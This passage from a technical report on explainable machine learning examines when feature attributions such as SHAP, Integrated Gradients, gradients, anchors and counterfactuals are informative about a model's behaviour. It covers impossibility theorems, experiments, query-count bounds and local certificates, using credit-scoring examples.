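The added term is 0 throughout the neighbourhood, so it doesn't change f there, but it lowers the attribution of feature j by c·E[w(Xⱼ)]. If E[w(Xⱼ)] is not zero, we can choose c to give feature j any attribution. By doing the same for every feature, we can combine any local behaviour with any list of attributions.

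This result assumes that the function class contains the piecewise linear functions used in the construction, and that the baseline has some chance of falling outside the neighbourhood.

Now take one function f₀ for which the null hypothesis is true and another, f₁, for which the alternative is true, and give them the same attribution a. The test rejects with probability h(a) in both cases. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − h(a) and its sensitivity at most h(a), so

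specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

This result, from Bilodeau and colleagues, holds for every rule h, including one designed with full knowledge of the baseline and the method.

The last step needs only that f₀ and f₁ share an attribution, so the conclusion also holds for much smaller classes of functions. The slope example still works if the user knows that no slope is steeper than 1. IG is informative for such functions because it reveals the baseline score, but that score does not show whether f is increasing or decreasing at 0.

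The attribution does occasionally settle the local question. If no slope is steeper than 1 and the attribution is −2.5, then f rises by 2.5 between 0 and 3. A function that fell throughout the interval from 0 to 1 could rise by at most 2 between 1 and 3, so f cannot be falling throughout the neighbourhood. This does not improve a test's worst-case score, because other functions in the class still have an attribution of 0.

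### Smaller neighbourhoods help only the gradient

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient succeeds where complete and linear methods fail, provided the neighbourhood is small enough. If the slope at x is positive, a small enough increase in the feature raises the score, by the definition of a derivative. The slope must be nonzero because a zero slope doesn't determine whether the function is flat nearby. For example, x² and the constant function 0 both have slope 0 at x = 0.

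Shrinking the neighbourhood does nothing for IG or SHAP. The baseline is still outside it, and the construction can still change f there.

The size of the neighbourhood in which the gradient is reliable depends on f, and the proof chooses δ after f. For f(x) = x − 50x², the slope at 0 is 1, but the score peaks at x = 0.01 and returns to its initial value at x = 0.02. Raising x from 0 to 0.1 because the slope is positive would lower the score by 0.4. A rich class contains functions with sharper peaks, so no single δ works for every function in the class.

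Limiting how fast the slope can change removes this problem. If the slope at x is c and changes at a rate of at most β, it keeps its sign within |c|/β of x. With c = 1 and β = 2, the user can rely on the slope's sign to predict whether the output will rise or fall for changes to x of up to 0.5.

IG and SHAP still fail in this smoother class. Suppose f has slope 1 up to x = 1, and its slope falls steadily to −1 between 1 and 2 and stays at −1 from 2 to 3. The slope changes at a rate of at most 2, and f(3) is again 0. The mirror image has the same properties, so IG and SHAP assign 0 to both functions at the input 0.

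### How the gradient can be reliable and uninformative

This success is consistent with the proof by Günther and colleagues that the gradient is fully uninformative for differentiable functions. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the task and let the neighbourhood be as small as f requires. Günther and colleagues ask what the gradient rules out on a finite sample of other inputs, which may all lie outside that neighbourhood.

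Both theorems apply to the function from the earlier proof, which equals x within 0.005 of 0 and −x at distances of 0.01 or more. Its gradient at 0 is 1, which gives the correct direction for changes of up to 0.005. A reader who used that gradient to predict the score of a real applicant at 0.3 would get the wrong sign.

IG and SHAP are less reliable than the gradient for questions about small changes to the input, but more reliable for determining whether the input scores higher than the baseline. Because both methods are complete, their attributions add up to the difference between the two scores, so the sum is positive exactly when the input scores higher. The gradient is no better than guessing in a rich class of functions, since a function with slope 1 at the input can have any score at the baseline.

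Günther and colleagues count the theorem as evidence for their conjecture that f can have useful local explanations at all inputs only if it is simple. The slope example shows that simplicity is not enough. Its functions have only one bend, but the attribution still does not determine the direction because it measures something else.

### How often the sign is wrong

A worst case may be rare, so the attribution's average performance matters. Errors can be common even in a simple family of functions.

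The following example is added here and does not come from the cited papers. Let f(x) = bx + ax², where a and b are independent and have a standard normal distribution. Suppose the baseline distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, and the explained input is 1. Then

- the attribution is f(1) − E[f(X)] = (b + a) − a = b;
- the gradient is b + 2a.

The squared term adds nothing to the attribution because its value at the input equals its average, but it adds 2a to the gradient. The attribution and the gradient have opposite signs with probability arctan(2)/π, or about 35%.

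Even for a linear function, the attribution can have a misleading sign if the input is below the mean of the baseline distribution. If f(x) = bx and the baseline has mean m, the attribution is b(x − m). An applicant with a below-average income therefore gets a negative attribution for income even if the score always rises with income. The attribution correctly compares the applicant with the average applicant, but the reader can't tell from it whether raising income would raise or lower the score without also knowing which side of the average the applicant is on.

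Even when we know whether the input is above or below the baseline average, the sign of its SHAP value may not tell us whether f is rising or falling. Suppose f(x) = eˣ, the baseline distribution is standard normal and the explained input is 0.1. The input is above average and f always rises, but interventional SHAP gives e^0.1 − e^0.5, which is about −0.54. The value is negative because a few very high outputs pull the average output above f(0.1).

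With a single baseline, the recourse failure in the slope example can happen only if f changes direction somewhere between the input and the baseline. If f only rises or only falls with the feature, dividing the IG attribution by xⱼ − x′ⱼ gives an average of slopes that all have the same sign, and baseline SHAP averages jumps that all have the same sign. A developer can therefore rule out this failure by constraining the model to be monotone. This does not settle the spurious-feature question, because a monotone function can be flat near the input and steep elsewhere, like the credit score.

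### Would giving up completeness solve the problem?

The theorem applies only to methods that are both complete and linear, so one response is to drop one of these axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. It starts with indicator functions, which are 1 inside some region and 0 outside it, and considers the right explanation for these clear. It then builds attributions for other models by adding the explanations of such functions.

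Dropping completeness does not by itself make a method reliable. For example, halving every IG attribution gives a method that is linear but not complete, and it fails in exactly the same way as IG. Both fail because their attributions depend on what f does outside the neighbourhood.

SmoothGrad is not complete, but its Gaussian noise puts some perturbed copies of the input outside any given neighbourhood. Suppose f has slope 1 within a distance of 1 from the input and slope s beyond that. If a share p of the copies lands within this distance, SmoothGrad gives p + (1 − p)·s. This is 0 when s = −p/(1 − p), and SmoothGrad then also gives 0 for the mirror-image function. The table gives the required slope for several noise levels.

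| Noise level σ | Slope outside the neighbourhood that makes SmoothGrad 0 |
|---|---|
| 2 | −0.62 |
| 1 | −2.15 |
| 0.5 | −21 |
| 0.25 | about −15,800 |

If slopes can be arbitrarily steep, SmoothGrad is no better than guessing at any noise level. If the user knows that no slope is steeper than 10, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 always gets this direction right, but σ = 1 can get it wrong. By comparison, a slope of only −0.5 was enough to make IG with baseline 3 give the wrong answer. In practice, SmoothGrad is very unlikely to fail this way when the noise is small compared with the neighbourhood.

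### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on real data. They repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy and computed feature attributions. For the recourse and spurious-feature tasks, they compared the conclusions drawn from the attributions with how each network behaved near the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested IG and SHAP on the recourse task with wine-quality data and on the spurious-feature task with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. In both examples, the methods did about as well as guessing, with the sensitivity and specificity of the tests adding up to about 1.

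The experiments also measured plain accuracy, which can be misleading if one answer is much more common. If a network's score rises with the feature in 80% of cases, someone who always answers "rising" is right 80% of the time, so an accuracy well above 50% doesn't show that the explanation helped. The tests based on IG and SHAP did no better than guessing that takes this imbalance into account.

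The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME beat IG and SHAP in some settings, as expected, because they can concentrate on inputs near x₀. In other settings, no method beat guessing. The theorem does not cover the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, so it cannot explain why they failed there. One possible cause is that the networks' slopes change within the neighbourhood, so even the correct slope at x₀ poorly predicts how the network behaves elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

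The theorem guarantees only that the test fails for some function in the class, so every trained network could have been an easy case. The measured rates are also averages over networks and inputs, not worst cases. The experiments are therefore separate evidence, although Bilodeau and colleagues describe the results for IG and SHAP as what the theory prescribes. For practitioners, the experiments are probably more worrying than the theorem because they concern networks produced by ordinary training. They do not show how IG and SHAP would perform on other kinds of model, such as monotone credit scores.

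### Replies and other readings

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, object that many critiques of SHAP, including this one, have appeared separately without explaining their common cause. They trace SHAP's limits to interactions between features. By their theorem, SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis about a function class exactly when no function in the class has interactions.

Enouen and Liu treat SHAP as a function over all inputs, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues consider a reader who has the explanation of a single input, which is what a refused applicant usually gets. This difference explains the apparent conflict with the slope example, in which f has one feature and so cannot have interactions. In that example, the SHAP value at x is f(x) − f(3), so anyone who has it at every x knows f up to a constant. At x = 0.1, it is 0.1 for the rising function and −0.1 for the falling one, which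 is enough to determine whether the function rises or falls.

Enouen and Liu similarly distinguish a feature whose attribution is zero at one input from a feature whose attribution is zero at every input. In the slope example, f can be steep at the input even if the attribution there is 0, but f would have to be constant for the attribution to be 0 at every input.

The negative half of their theorem must also depend on how the reader uses the attributions. By completeness, someone who had every feature's SHAP value at every input could add them up and recover f up to a constant, with or without interactions. But interactions make each feature's own value ambiguous. If f = x₁·x₂ and the features are independent with mean 0, x₁ gets 1/2 at (1, 1), the same value it would get if f were x₁/2, which has no interaction.

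Enouen and Liu use the version of SHAP that averages over inputs sharing the known feature values. In this version, correlated features count as interacting even when f is a sum of one-feature functions, so many additive models trained on real data do not meet the condition for success.

Enouen and Liu propose a check that uses a generalised additive model, which is a sum of one-feature functions. A practitioner trains this model on the same data as the original. If it matches the original's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, SHAP can generally be trusted on that dataset. Otherwise, the practitioner should be wary of SHAP. Enouen and Liu report a large gap between the two kinds of model in classifying bird photographs. They also note that on many tabular datasets, additive models whose terms each use at most two features perform as well as the best models.

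The check can reveal that interactions are blurring the attributions, but it doesn't help a reader who has only one explanation. Both functions in the slope example are additive, so they would pass, and their attributions at 0 would still be the same. A practitioner whose model passes could instead show people the additive model's one-feature curves, which would show the direction at each input.

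*Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes the theorem to show that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep, and argues that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two disagreeing methods is correct. This is a fair description of disputes over how to divide an interaction, where no fact about f favours one division, but it fits the results of Bilodeau and colleagues less well. Whether an applicant's score rises when they save slightly more has a definite answer, and a method can get it wrong while satisfying all its axioms. Bilodeau and colleagues start from the view that understanding a model is not well defined until someone has named a concrete task.

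## Do SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals face the same limits?

SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals all depend on how f behaves away from the explained input, so the proofs about the gradient do not cover them. Günther and colleagues prove a separate theorem for each, showing that the explanation is uninformative if the function class is rich enough. This means that any pattern of scores on other inputs that is consistent with the prediction is also consistent with the explanation. The exceptions are anchors with no counterexamples and counterfactuals that are certain to be the closest.

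Most of these theorems concern decision trees. Except in one example below, they assume that the data have positive density everywhere.

### SHAP on deep trees

Interventional SHAP evaluates f at inputs that take some feature values from x₀ and the rest from the data. When no values come from x₀, the average of f over these inputs is its overall mean. The SHAP values therefore depend only on that mean and on the values of f at inputs that share at least one coordinate with x₀. With two features, those inputs form two lines through x₀, which have probability zero, so a random sample misses them.

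To prove that SHAP is fully uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, let g be any tree with the same score as f at x₀. We can build a tree h that equals f on the cross and has g's scores in a tiny box around each sampled input, then adjust h elsewhere until its mean equals the mean of f. Then h has the same SHAP values as f and the same scores as g at the sampled inputs. The proof needs unlimited depth because h may need many more leaves than f or g.

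For example, suppose that two features are uniform on the unit square and we explain the input (0.7, 0.7). Let f be 1 when x₁ is at least 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and let g be the same function with x₂ in place of x₁. SHAP gives (0.4, 0) for f and (0, 0.4) for g. Now let h equal f inside a narrow cross-shaped strip centred on the explained input, and g everywhere else. The strip is symmetric in the two features, so h has the same mean as f and g, 0.6, and its SHAP values are (0.4, 0). These values attribute the difference from the mean entirely to x₁, although h depends only on x₂ outside the strip.

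Günther and colleagues state the theorem for scores between −1 and 1, but their proof adjusts the mean, which may require a score outside that range. If f equals 1 everywhere, SHAP reveals that the mean is 1, so almost every score must be 1. The proof works for every f if scores can be any number.

SHAP remains uninformative even when the user knows that f is a sum of one-feature trees. To construct h, one can change only the first part of f. No two sampled inputs share a value of x₁, so one can change this part in a narrow interval around each sampled value to produce g's scores, and correct its mean elsewhere. Enouen and Liu found that SHAP succeeds on additive functions, but in their setting the user has the SHAP values at every input.

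### Data on a diagonal

SHAP can also be uninformative because it evaluates inputs that never occur. Suppose a grid divides the unit square into equal cells and f is constant on each one. If the data cover the whole square, SHAP is informative. A large enough sample can include every cell, which determines f and therefore its mean, and SHAP rules out any pattern of cell values with the wrong mean.

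Now suppose that all the data lie on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ and that the user already knows the mean score is 0. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is then fully uninformative. For example, take a grid of four cells where the score is 1 when both features are high and −1 when both are low. No real input has one high and one low feature, but SHAP still uses the scores of such inputs. If those scores are 1 when x₁ is high and −1 when it is low, an input with both features high gets SHAP values of (1, 0). If they depend on x₂ in the same way, it gets (0, 1), even though every real input has the same score in both cases.

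### Anchors

Suppose an anchor has a precision of 0.95, meaning that 95% of the inputs satisfying its rule get the same classification as x₀, and 1,000 sampled inputs satisfy the rule. A deep enough tree can give all 1,000 the opposite classification by putting each in its own tiny leaf. It can then give a further region the opposite classification too, so that this happens for exactly 5% of the inputs satisfying the rule and the anchor's precision is still 0.95. For trees of unlimited depth, an anchor with precision below 1 therefore rules out no pattern of classifications on the sampled inputs.

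This proof chooses the tree after seeing the sample. For a tree fixed in advance, a new input drawn at random from those satisfying the rule gets the stated classification 95% of the time. The chance that 1,000 independent draws all get a different classification is 0.05¹⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. An imperfect anchor therefore supports a claim about frequencies, but the user can't be certain about any particular applicant.

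A perfect anchor, with a precision of exactly 1, is informative even for arbitrarily deep trees. Its rule describes a box with positive probability in which almost every input has the same classification, so the anchor rules out any pattern that classifies the inputs in that box differently.

### Counterfactuals

In the example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. If f can be any continuous function, the bank might still refuse someone on £45,100. A continuous function can match any finite set of scores, so some continuous function will always fit the prediction, the counterfactual and any choice of scores on the sample. Differentiable functions and deep trees are just as flexible. Günther and colleagues conclude that weak counterfactuals, which need not be the closest, are fully uninformative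 for all three classes.

A known limit on how fast the score changes makes weak counterfactuals informative. Suppose the score changes by at most 0.1 per £1,000 of income, and the score at £45,000 is 0.2 above the pass mark. Everyone within £2,000 of that income then passes. The theorem assumes that the bank reports this score, but the counterfactual is informative even without it. A user who knows only the limit and that someone on £45,000 passes can infer that someone on £46,000 scores at most 0.1 below the pass mark. The prediction at £30,000 alone would allow a much larger shortfall.

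A strong counterfactual, which must be the closest one, is informative for all of these classes without any such limit, because it guarantees that every input closer to x₀ gets the same classification as x₀. In the worked example, the nearest refusal is about 1 unit from the approved applicant at (2, 1), so the bank approves everyone within that distance. This follows from the distance alone, even if the bank doesn't say where the nearest refusal is.

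### Counting the leaves of a shallow tree

All three methods become informative if the user knows that the tree's depth is at most K. Such a tree has at most 2ᴷ leaves, each with a single score, so a large enough sample can cover every leaf.

Counterfactuals are the simplest case. Suppose a tree of depth 2 uses one feature, so it has at most four leaves. It refuses an applicant whose feature value is 0.5, and the counterfactual is an approval at 0.6. Given only the refusal, the tree could also approve at 0.4, refuse at 0.3 and approve at 0.2, since those four decisions need only four leaves. The counterfactual rules this pattern out, because adding the approval at 0.6 makes five alternating decisions, which would need a fifth leaf.

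For SHAP, the proof uses the mean. For example, a tree might have a single split on one feature that is uniform between 0 and 1. If the explained input is 0.3, with a score of 0 and a SHAP value of −0.5, the tree's mean score is 0.5. If the score at 0.4 is not 0, the split must lie between 0.3 and 0.4, and everything above it has the same score. That score must then be between 0.71 and 0.83 to give a mean of 0.5. The prediction alone would allow any score at 0.4. In deeper trees, the sample must include an input from every leaf before the mean restricts the scores elsewhere in this way.

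An anchor's precision acts in the same way as the mean. Suppose the function has a single split on the same feature, the explained input x₀ is 0.5, and the rule "x ≥ 0.2" has precision 0.9. The inputs that satisfy the rule but are classified differently from x₀ must all lie at one end of the rule's range, either below 0.28 or above 0.92. Every input between these values therefore gets the same classification as x₀, even though the anchor is imperfect.

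These guarantees weaken quickly as the limit on depth rises. At depth 20 a tree can have more than a million leaves, and the proof for counterfactuals needs a sample of about that size. Boosted models add up the scores of many trees. A sum of 100 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree, but its depth can be as high as 600, and a limit that high is of almost no practical use.

### Guarantees about regions

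For rich classes, the explanations that succeed guarantee the classification throughout a region with positive probability, either the box of a perfect anchor or the ball around x₀ that a strong counterfactual implies. SHAP reveals the mean score, and an imperfect anchor reveals the share of inputs in its box that are classified like x₀. These averages are not enough, because a deep tree can offset any change at the sampled inputs with a change elsewhere.

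Otherwise, the user must know something about the function class that extends a fact about one input to its neighbours. A limit on how fast the score changes does this for weak counterfactuals. It also makes SHAP informative when the possible inputs form a bounded set, by the argument given earlier for SmoothGrad. A dense enough sample then nearly determines the mean, so SHAP excludes patterns that would imply a different one. (Günther and colleagues do not discuss this case.)

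Practical methods rarely guarantee anything about a whole region. The anchors algorithm estimates precision by sampling and normally accepts rules that are 95% precise. Even a rule that fails on 0.3% of inputs would show no failures in 1,000 samples about 5% of the time. Counterfactual searches usually stop without proving that no closer input exists. Some searches change only one feature at a time. Günther and colleagues show that even an exact solution to this easier search problem is uninformative for rich classes of functions, because it concerns only the lines through x₀ parallel to the axes, which have probability zero.

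Automated reasoning can provide guarantees. Marques-Silva and Huang's *Explainability is Not a Game* describes abductive explanations, minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are. Logical solvers can compute them for several kinds of model, though this can take a lot of computation. However, these explanations fix features at exact values, which have probability zero if the features are continuous. To be informative in the sense used here, they would then have to allow ranges of values.

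### Why more explanations do not help

Günther and colleagues prove that, as with gradients, SHAP explanations or weak counterfactuals for any finite number of inputs are uninformative about f wherever a single one is fully uninformative. The user learns the predictions at the explained inputs, but the explanations add nothing to them.

The earlier constructions still work because each explanation constrains f only on a small part of the input space or through an average. Even with a million SHAP explanations, the inputs that share a coordinate with any explained input have probability zero, so one can change f around the sampled inputs as before and correct the mean elsewhere.

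For imperfect anchors, the theorem requires that their rules do not overlap. Suppose one feature is uniform between 0 and 1. The first anchor covers the whole range with precision 0.9, so it fails on 0.1 of the range. The second covers only the lower half, with precision 0.8 for the same classification, so it also fails on 0.1 of the range. All the failures must then be in the lower half, so the two imperfect anchors together amount to a perfect one for the upper half.

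### Discarding features with aggregate SHAP values

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over many inputs and discard the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can discard a feature the function depends on, even if the average is exactly 0. In their example, the data lie on a ring and f depends on both features, but the first feature has a SHAP value of 0 at every point of the ring. They used a linear program to choose f's scores off the ring so that they hide the dependence on the first feature.

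Their remedy is the extended distribution, which draws each feature independently from its own marginal distribution. Its support contains every combination of the values the features take separately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that f ignores a feature throughout this support exactly when the feature's SHAP value is 0 everywhere in it.

The proof is short for two independent features. Let m₁(x₁) be the average of f with x₁ fixed, m₂(x₂) the average with x₂ fixed, and m the overall mean. If the SHAP value of feature 1 is 0 for every combination of values, then

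f(x₁, x₂) − m₂(x₂) + m₁(x₁) − m = 0

Averaging over x₂ gives 2·m₁(x₁) − 2m = 0, so m₁(x₁) = m for every x₁. Substituting this into the equation gives f(x₁, x₂) = m₂(x₂), so f does not depend on x₁. On the ring, the equation holds only for combinations of x₁ and x₂ that occur there, so we cannot average it over all values of x₂.

A second theorem covers SHAP values that are small but not zero. It assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1, and that the SHAP values and their mean absolute values are both computed over the extended distribution. If there are d features and one has a mean absolute SHAP value of at most ε, some function that ignores that feature approximates f with a mean squared error below d²ε.

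This bound is useful only when ε is very small. Always predicting 0.5 already gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so with 10 features the theorem adds nothing unless ε is below 0.0025. The error is also an average over the extended distribution, so it could be much larger on real inputs if they occupy only a small part of that distribution.

In practice, shuffling each column of the data separately approximates the extended distribution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP on shuffled data, with an extra term for the difference between the computed average and its large-sample limit. This does not contradict the theorem about finite collections of explanations, because the extra term depends on f, and a finite sample cannot bound it with certainty if f may be an arbitrarily deep tree.

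### Shapley values that mislead about importance

Even informative SHAP values can mislead people about which features matter. *Explainability is Not a Game* gives the example of a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will do. It predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, it predicts 7 if they study arts and come from an urban household, 4 if they study arts and come from a non-urban household, and 0 if they study anything else.

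In one example, a model predicts 1 for an honours student from an urban household who studies science. Honours status alone guarantees this prediction, and it is the only feature that would change the prediction if altered by itself. Yet if all combinations of features are equally likely, the SHAP values are 0 for honours status, 0.08 for the urban household and −0.5 for science.

The 0 comes from effects that cancel out. Learning the student's honours status lowers the expected number of activities from 1.42 to 1 if nothing else is known about the student, but raises it from 0.5 to 1 if the student is known to study science. Changing the predictions of 7 and 4 to 3 and 2 gives honours status the largest value, 0.28, although the tree treats honours students exactly as before.

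Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature irrelevant if it appears in no abductive explanation of the prediction. They prove that, for any number of features above two or three, there are Boolean functions for which SHAP gives misleading information about relevance. They also checked every non-constant Boolean function of four variables, and more than 99% showed at least one of the problems they list. None showed the complete reversal in the student example, where the only relevant feature gets a SHAP score of 0 and every irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to Lipschitz functions, so limiting how fast the function's output changes does not remove the problem.

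In SHAP's defence, its values divide up the difference between this student's prediction and the average, and arts students' predictions do affect that average. Relevance instead concerns what guarantees the prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) supports the relevance criterion by showing that the smallest sets of feature changes that alter a classification never include irrelevant features. This means that someone who wants to know what would change the classification should not rely on the size of the SHAP values, but it doesn't show that SHAP miscalculates its own quantity.

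In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) attribute the fault to the choice of v(S), the score with only the features in S filled in, and propose changing v(S) while keeping the Shapley value. For example, one could replace each prediction in the student example with 1 if it matches the explained prediction and 0 otherwise. The SHAP values would then be 0.5 for honours status and 0 for the other features. But this would not help with Boolean classifiers, because their predictions are already 0 or 1 and the replacement could only reverse the signs of their SHAP values.

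A stricter value function sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise. Adding an irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so irrelevant features get a Shapley value of 0. Every relevant feature gets a positive value because it completes at least one minimal sufficient set. These values no longer add up to the difference between the score and its average, so they would not suit someone who wants to break an insurance premium down by feature.

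The table brings together the results on informativeness, including those for the gradient methods.

| Explanation | Where it is uninformative | What makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a known limit on the gradient's length | A known limit on how fast the gradient changes |
| Exact IG and SmoothGrad | Continuously differentiable functions with no limit on the gradient's length | A known limit on the gradient's length |
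| SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth, including sums of one-feature trees | A known limit on depth |
| SHAP with data on a diagonal | Grid functions with a known mean of 0 | For grid functions, data throughout the square |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of unlimited depth | A known limit on depth, or a precision of exactly 1 |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth, continuous functions and differentiable functions | A known limit on depth or on how fast the score changes, or proof that no closer counterfactual exists |

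## What should someone choosing an explanation do?

The first step is to decide what the explanation is for, because each method guarantees the answer to a different question. In the worked example, an applicant with half a year in the job and savings of 0.5 scores 0.75 and needs 1 for approval. The table matches four questions this applicant might ask with explanations that answer them.

| Question | Suitable explanation | Answer for the applicant at (0.5, 0.5) |
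|---|---|---|
| What would a tiny change do? | Raw gradient | (1, 0.5) |
| Why is the score lower than that of the applicant at (2, 1)? | IG or baseline SHAP, with (2, 1) as the baseline | (−0.5, −0.25) |
| What is the smallest change that leads to approval? | Closest counterfactual | Move to (0.7, 0.6) |
| Which other applicants is the bank certain to refuse? | Perfect anchor | Everyone with x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ < 1 |

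Each match rests on an earlier result. The sign of a nonzero slope correctly shows whether a small enough change raises or lowers the score. IG and SHAP attributions add up to the difference between two scores because both methods satisfy completeness. If approval is within reach, the closest counterfactual always leads to it. However, the closest counterfactual can differ sharply between similar applicants, and when it does, a list of options may serve them better. A perfect anchor guarantees the same decision throughout a region.

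The baseline should be the comparison the reader has in mind. An applicant who wants to know why a colleague got a loan needs the colleague as the baseline, not an all-zeros input or the average customer. Someone who wants a linear approximation over a range of continuous features should start with a method that at least recovers linear functions exactly.

None of these explanations reliably predicts the effect of a specific larger change. If the applicant stays in the job for another year, the gradient predicts a score of 1.75, but the model gives 1.25.

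### Asking the model directly

A single query can answer that question exactly, without an explanation method. Questions about every input in a range can take far more queries. An example is whether any combination of small changes to ten pixels changes a classifier's output.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries this takes. Suppose that each of p features can rise by up to δ, and let f measure the change in the score from the explained input. The user knows that f changes by at most L times the largest change in any single feature. The task is to tell functions that never rise above 0 in this range from functions that reach at least ε somewhere in it. The proposed test queries n random inputs in the range and reports an effect if any of them scores above 0. It never raises a false alarm, and according to the theorem in the paper's appendix it detects a real effect with probability

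1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ)ⁿ

The main text's informal version for p = 1 describes a test that reports an effect only when a score exceeds ε. This test would miss a function that peaks at exactly ε. The appendix correctly uses 0 as the threshold.

The factor 2 is a more serious problem, and it appears in both versions. A function that reaches ε at some input is still positive at every input within ε/L of it. With one feature, this interval has length 2ε/L, which is where the 2 comes from. But if the peak lies at the end of the range, half of the interval falls outside. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the function max(0, x − 0.04) is positive on only a fifth of the range, while the formula assumes two fifths. The probability that the test can actually guarantee is

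1 − (1 − (ε/(Lδ))ᵖ)ⁿ

For one feature, the correction raises the number of queries needed for a 90% chance of detection from 5 to 11. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues say that roughly 20,000 evaluations are enough for a sensitivity of over 90%. Their formula gives about 22,000, but the corrected one gives about 22.5 million, because the factor of 2 is raised to the tenth power.

A regular grid does much better than random queries. (This argument and the lower bound that follows are this report's additions.) The grid divides each feature's range into three equal parts and has one query for every combination of their midpoints. Every input is then within 0.0084 of some query in every feature, so a function that reaches 0.01 anywhere is positive at one of the queries. Three queries are enough for one feature, and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 are enough for ten, with no chance of missing an effect of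 that size.

No test can do much better than the grid. The ten-feature range has room for 59,049 non-overlapping narrow peaks of height 0.01, so each query can detect at most one of them. A test that never raises a false alarm therefore has a sensitivity of at most n/59,049 after n queries. With 20,000 queries that is 34%, so no test can achieve what Bilodeau and colleagues describe. They prove a lower bound of the same kind, but they use only the 1,024 peaks that fit entirely inside the range, which are too few to reveal the error.

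| Features | Queries by the published formula, for 90% | Random queries needed to guarantee 90% | Grid queries, for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 57 | 9 |
| 5 | 224 | 7,195 | 243 |
| 10 | About 22,000 | About 22.5 million | 59,049 |
| 20 | About 210 million | About 2 × 10¹⁴ | About 3.5 billion |

The number of queries grows exponentially because the question covers all joint changes to the features. If the user cares only about changing one feature at a time, three queries per feature are enough, or 30 for ten features. For most applicants, the question about single changes is more realistic. The calculation also requires a known L, because otherwise a peak could be narrow enough to fit between any finite set of queries.

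### Adding a certificate to the gradient

A bank that does not want to answer unlimited queries can publish a gradient together with a statement of how far it can be trusted. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as one that comes with a radius r and a number β such that

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β·‖x − y‖

for all x and y within r of x₀. They prove that such a gradient is informative for continuously differentiable functions with a known limit on the gradient's length, where the gradient alone is fully uninformative. As with functions that are smooth everywhere, the score must stay within β·‖x − x₀‖²/2 of the tangent inside the ball. Outside it, the certificate promises nothing.

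For the applicant at (0.5, 0.5), the bank could report the gradient (1, 0.5) with r = 0.5 and β = 0, since the score is linear until x₁ reaches 1. The applicant could then work out that (0.7, 0.6) scores exactly 1. The applicant could also tell from the certificate not to use the gradient to predict the effect of another full year in the job, because that change is larger than r.

For a ReLU network, a developer can compute such a radius exactly. Near x₀, the input zⱼ to each unit j is a linear function of the network's input until some unit switches on or off. The distance to the nearest point where unit j would switch is |zⱼ|/‖∇zⱼ‖, and the smallest of these distances is a valid r with β = 0. In the credit score, the only unit's input is 1 − x₁ = 0.5 and its gradient has length 1, so r = 0.5. A large network has many units, so the radius may be tiny. Beyond it the gradient usually jumps,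 and then no value of β is valid.

Tree models allow a similar calculation. Each tree's score is constant on the box formed by the leaf that contains x₀. For a sum of trees, the developer can intersect these boxes, and the total score is constant on the intersection. This gives a perfect anchor even for a deep model, but with hundreds of trees, the box may be too small to be useful.

Networks with smooth units have a finite β, which a developer can bound from the weights. Bounds that hold everywhere tend to be loose, so it is better to compute one for the neighbourhood in question. If a softplus unit with s = 10 replaces the ReLU in the credit score, its second derivative can be as high as 2.5, so the global bound on the error is 0.31 at a distance of 0.5. For the applicant at (2, 1), the second derivative within that distance is at most 0.07, and the error is below 0.01.

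Bounds on the slope have the same weakness. A common one multiplies the norms of a network's weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Ten layers in a row that each compute x as max(0, x) − max(0, −x) still output x, whose slope is 1, but the product of the norms is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Even the exact steepest slope can give an overly cautious guarantee. The credit score's steepest slope is 1.12 and the applicant at (2, 1) is 0.5 above the pass mark. This guarantees approval within a distance of 0.45, but the nearest refusal is about 1 away.

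A developer can also choose a model that makes certificates easier to give. For a classifier, limiting the slope need not reduce accuracy, because dividing every score and the pass mark by 10 makes all slopes ten times smaller without changing any decision. The slope matters only relative to the score's distance from the pass mark. A limit on curvature is more restrictive, although Wang and colleagues reported no significant loss of accuracy when they penalised curvature during training.

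Limiting a tree's depth can reduce its accuracy. A tree needs a depth of 10 and 1,024 leaves to reproduce a score that adds up ten yes-or-no features, while a linear model needs ten weights. The loss depends on the data, so a developer should train both kinds of model and compare them before deciding.

### Naming features that the applicant can use

Lenders rarely offer queries or certificates. US law requires them to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and many do so by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun examine how often such a list helps someone get approved.

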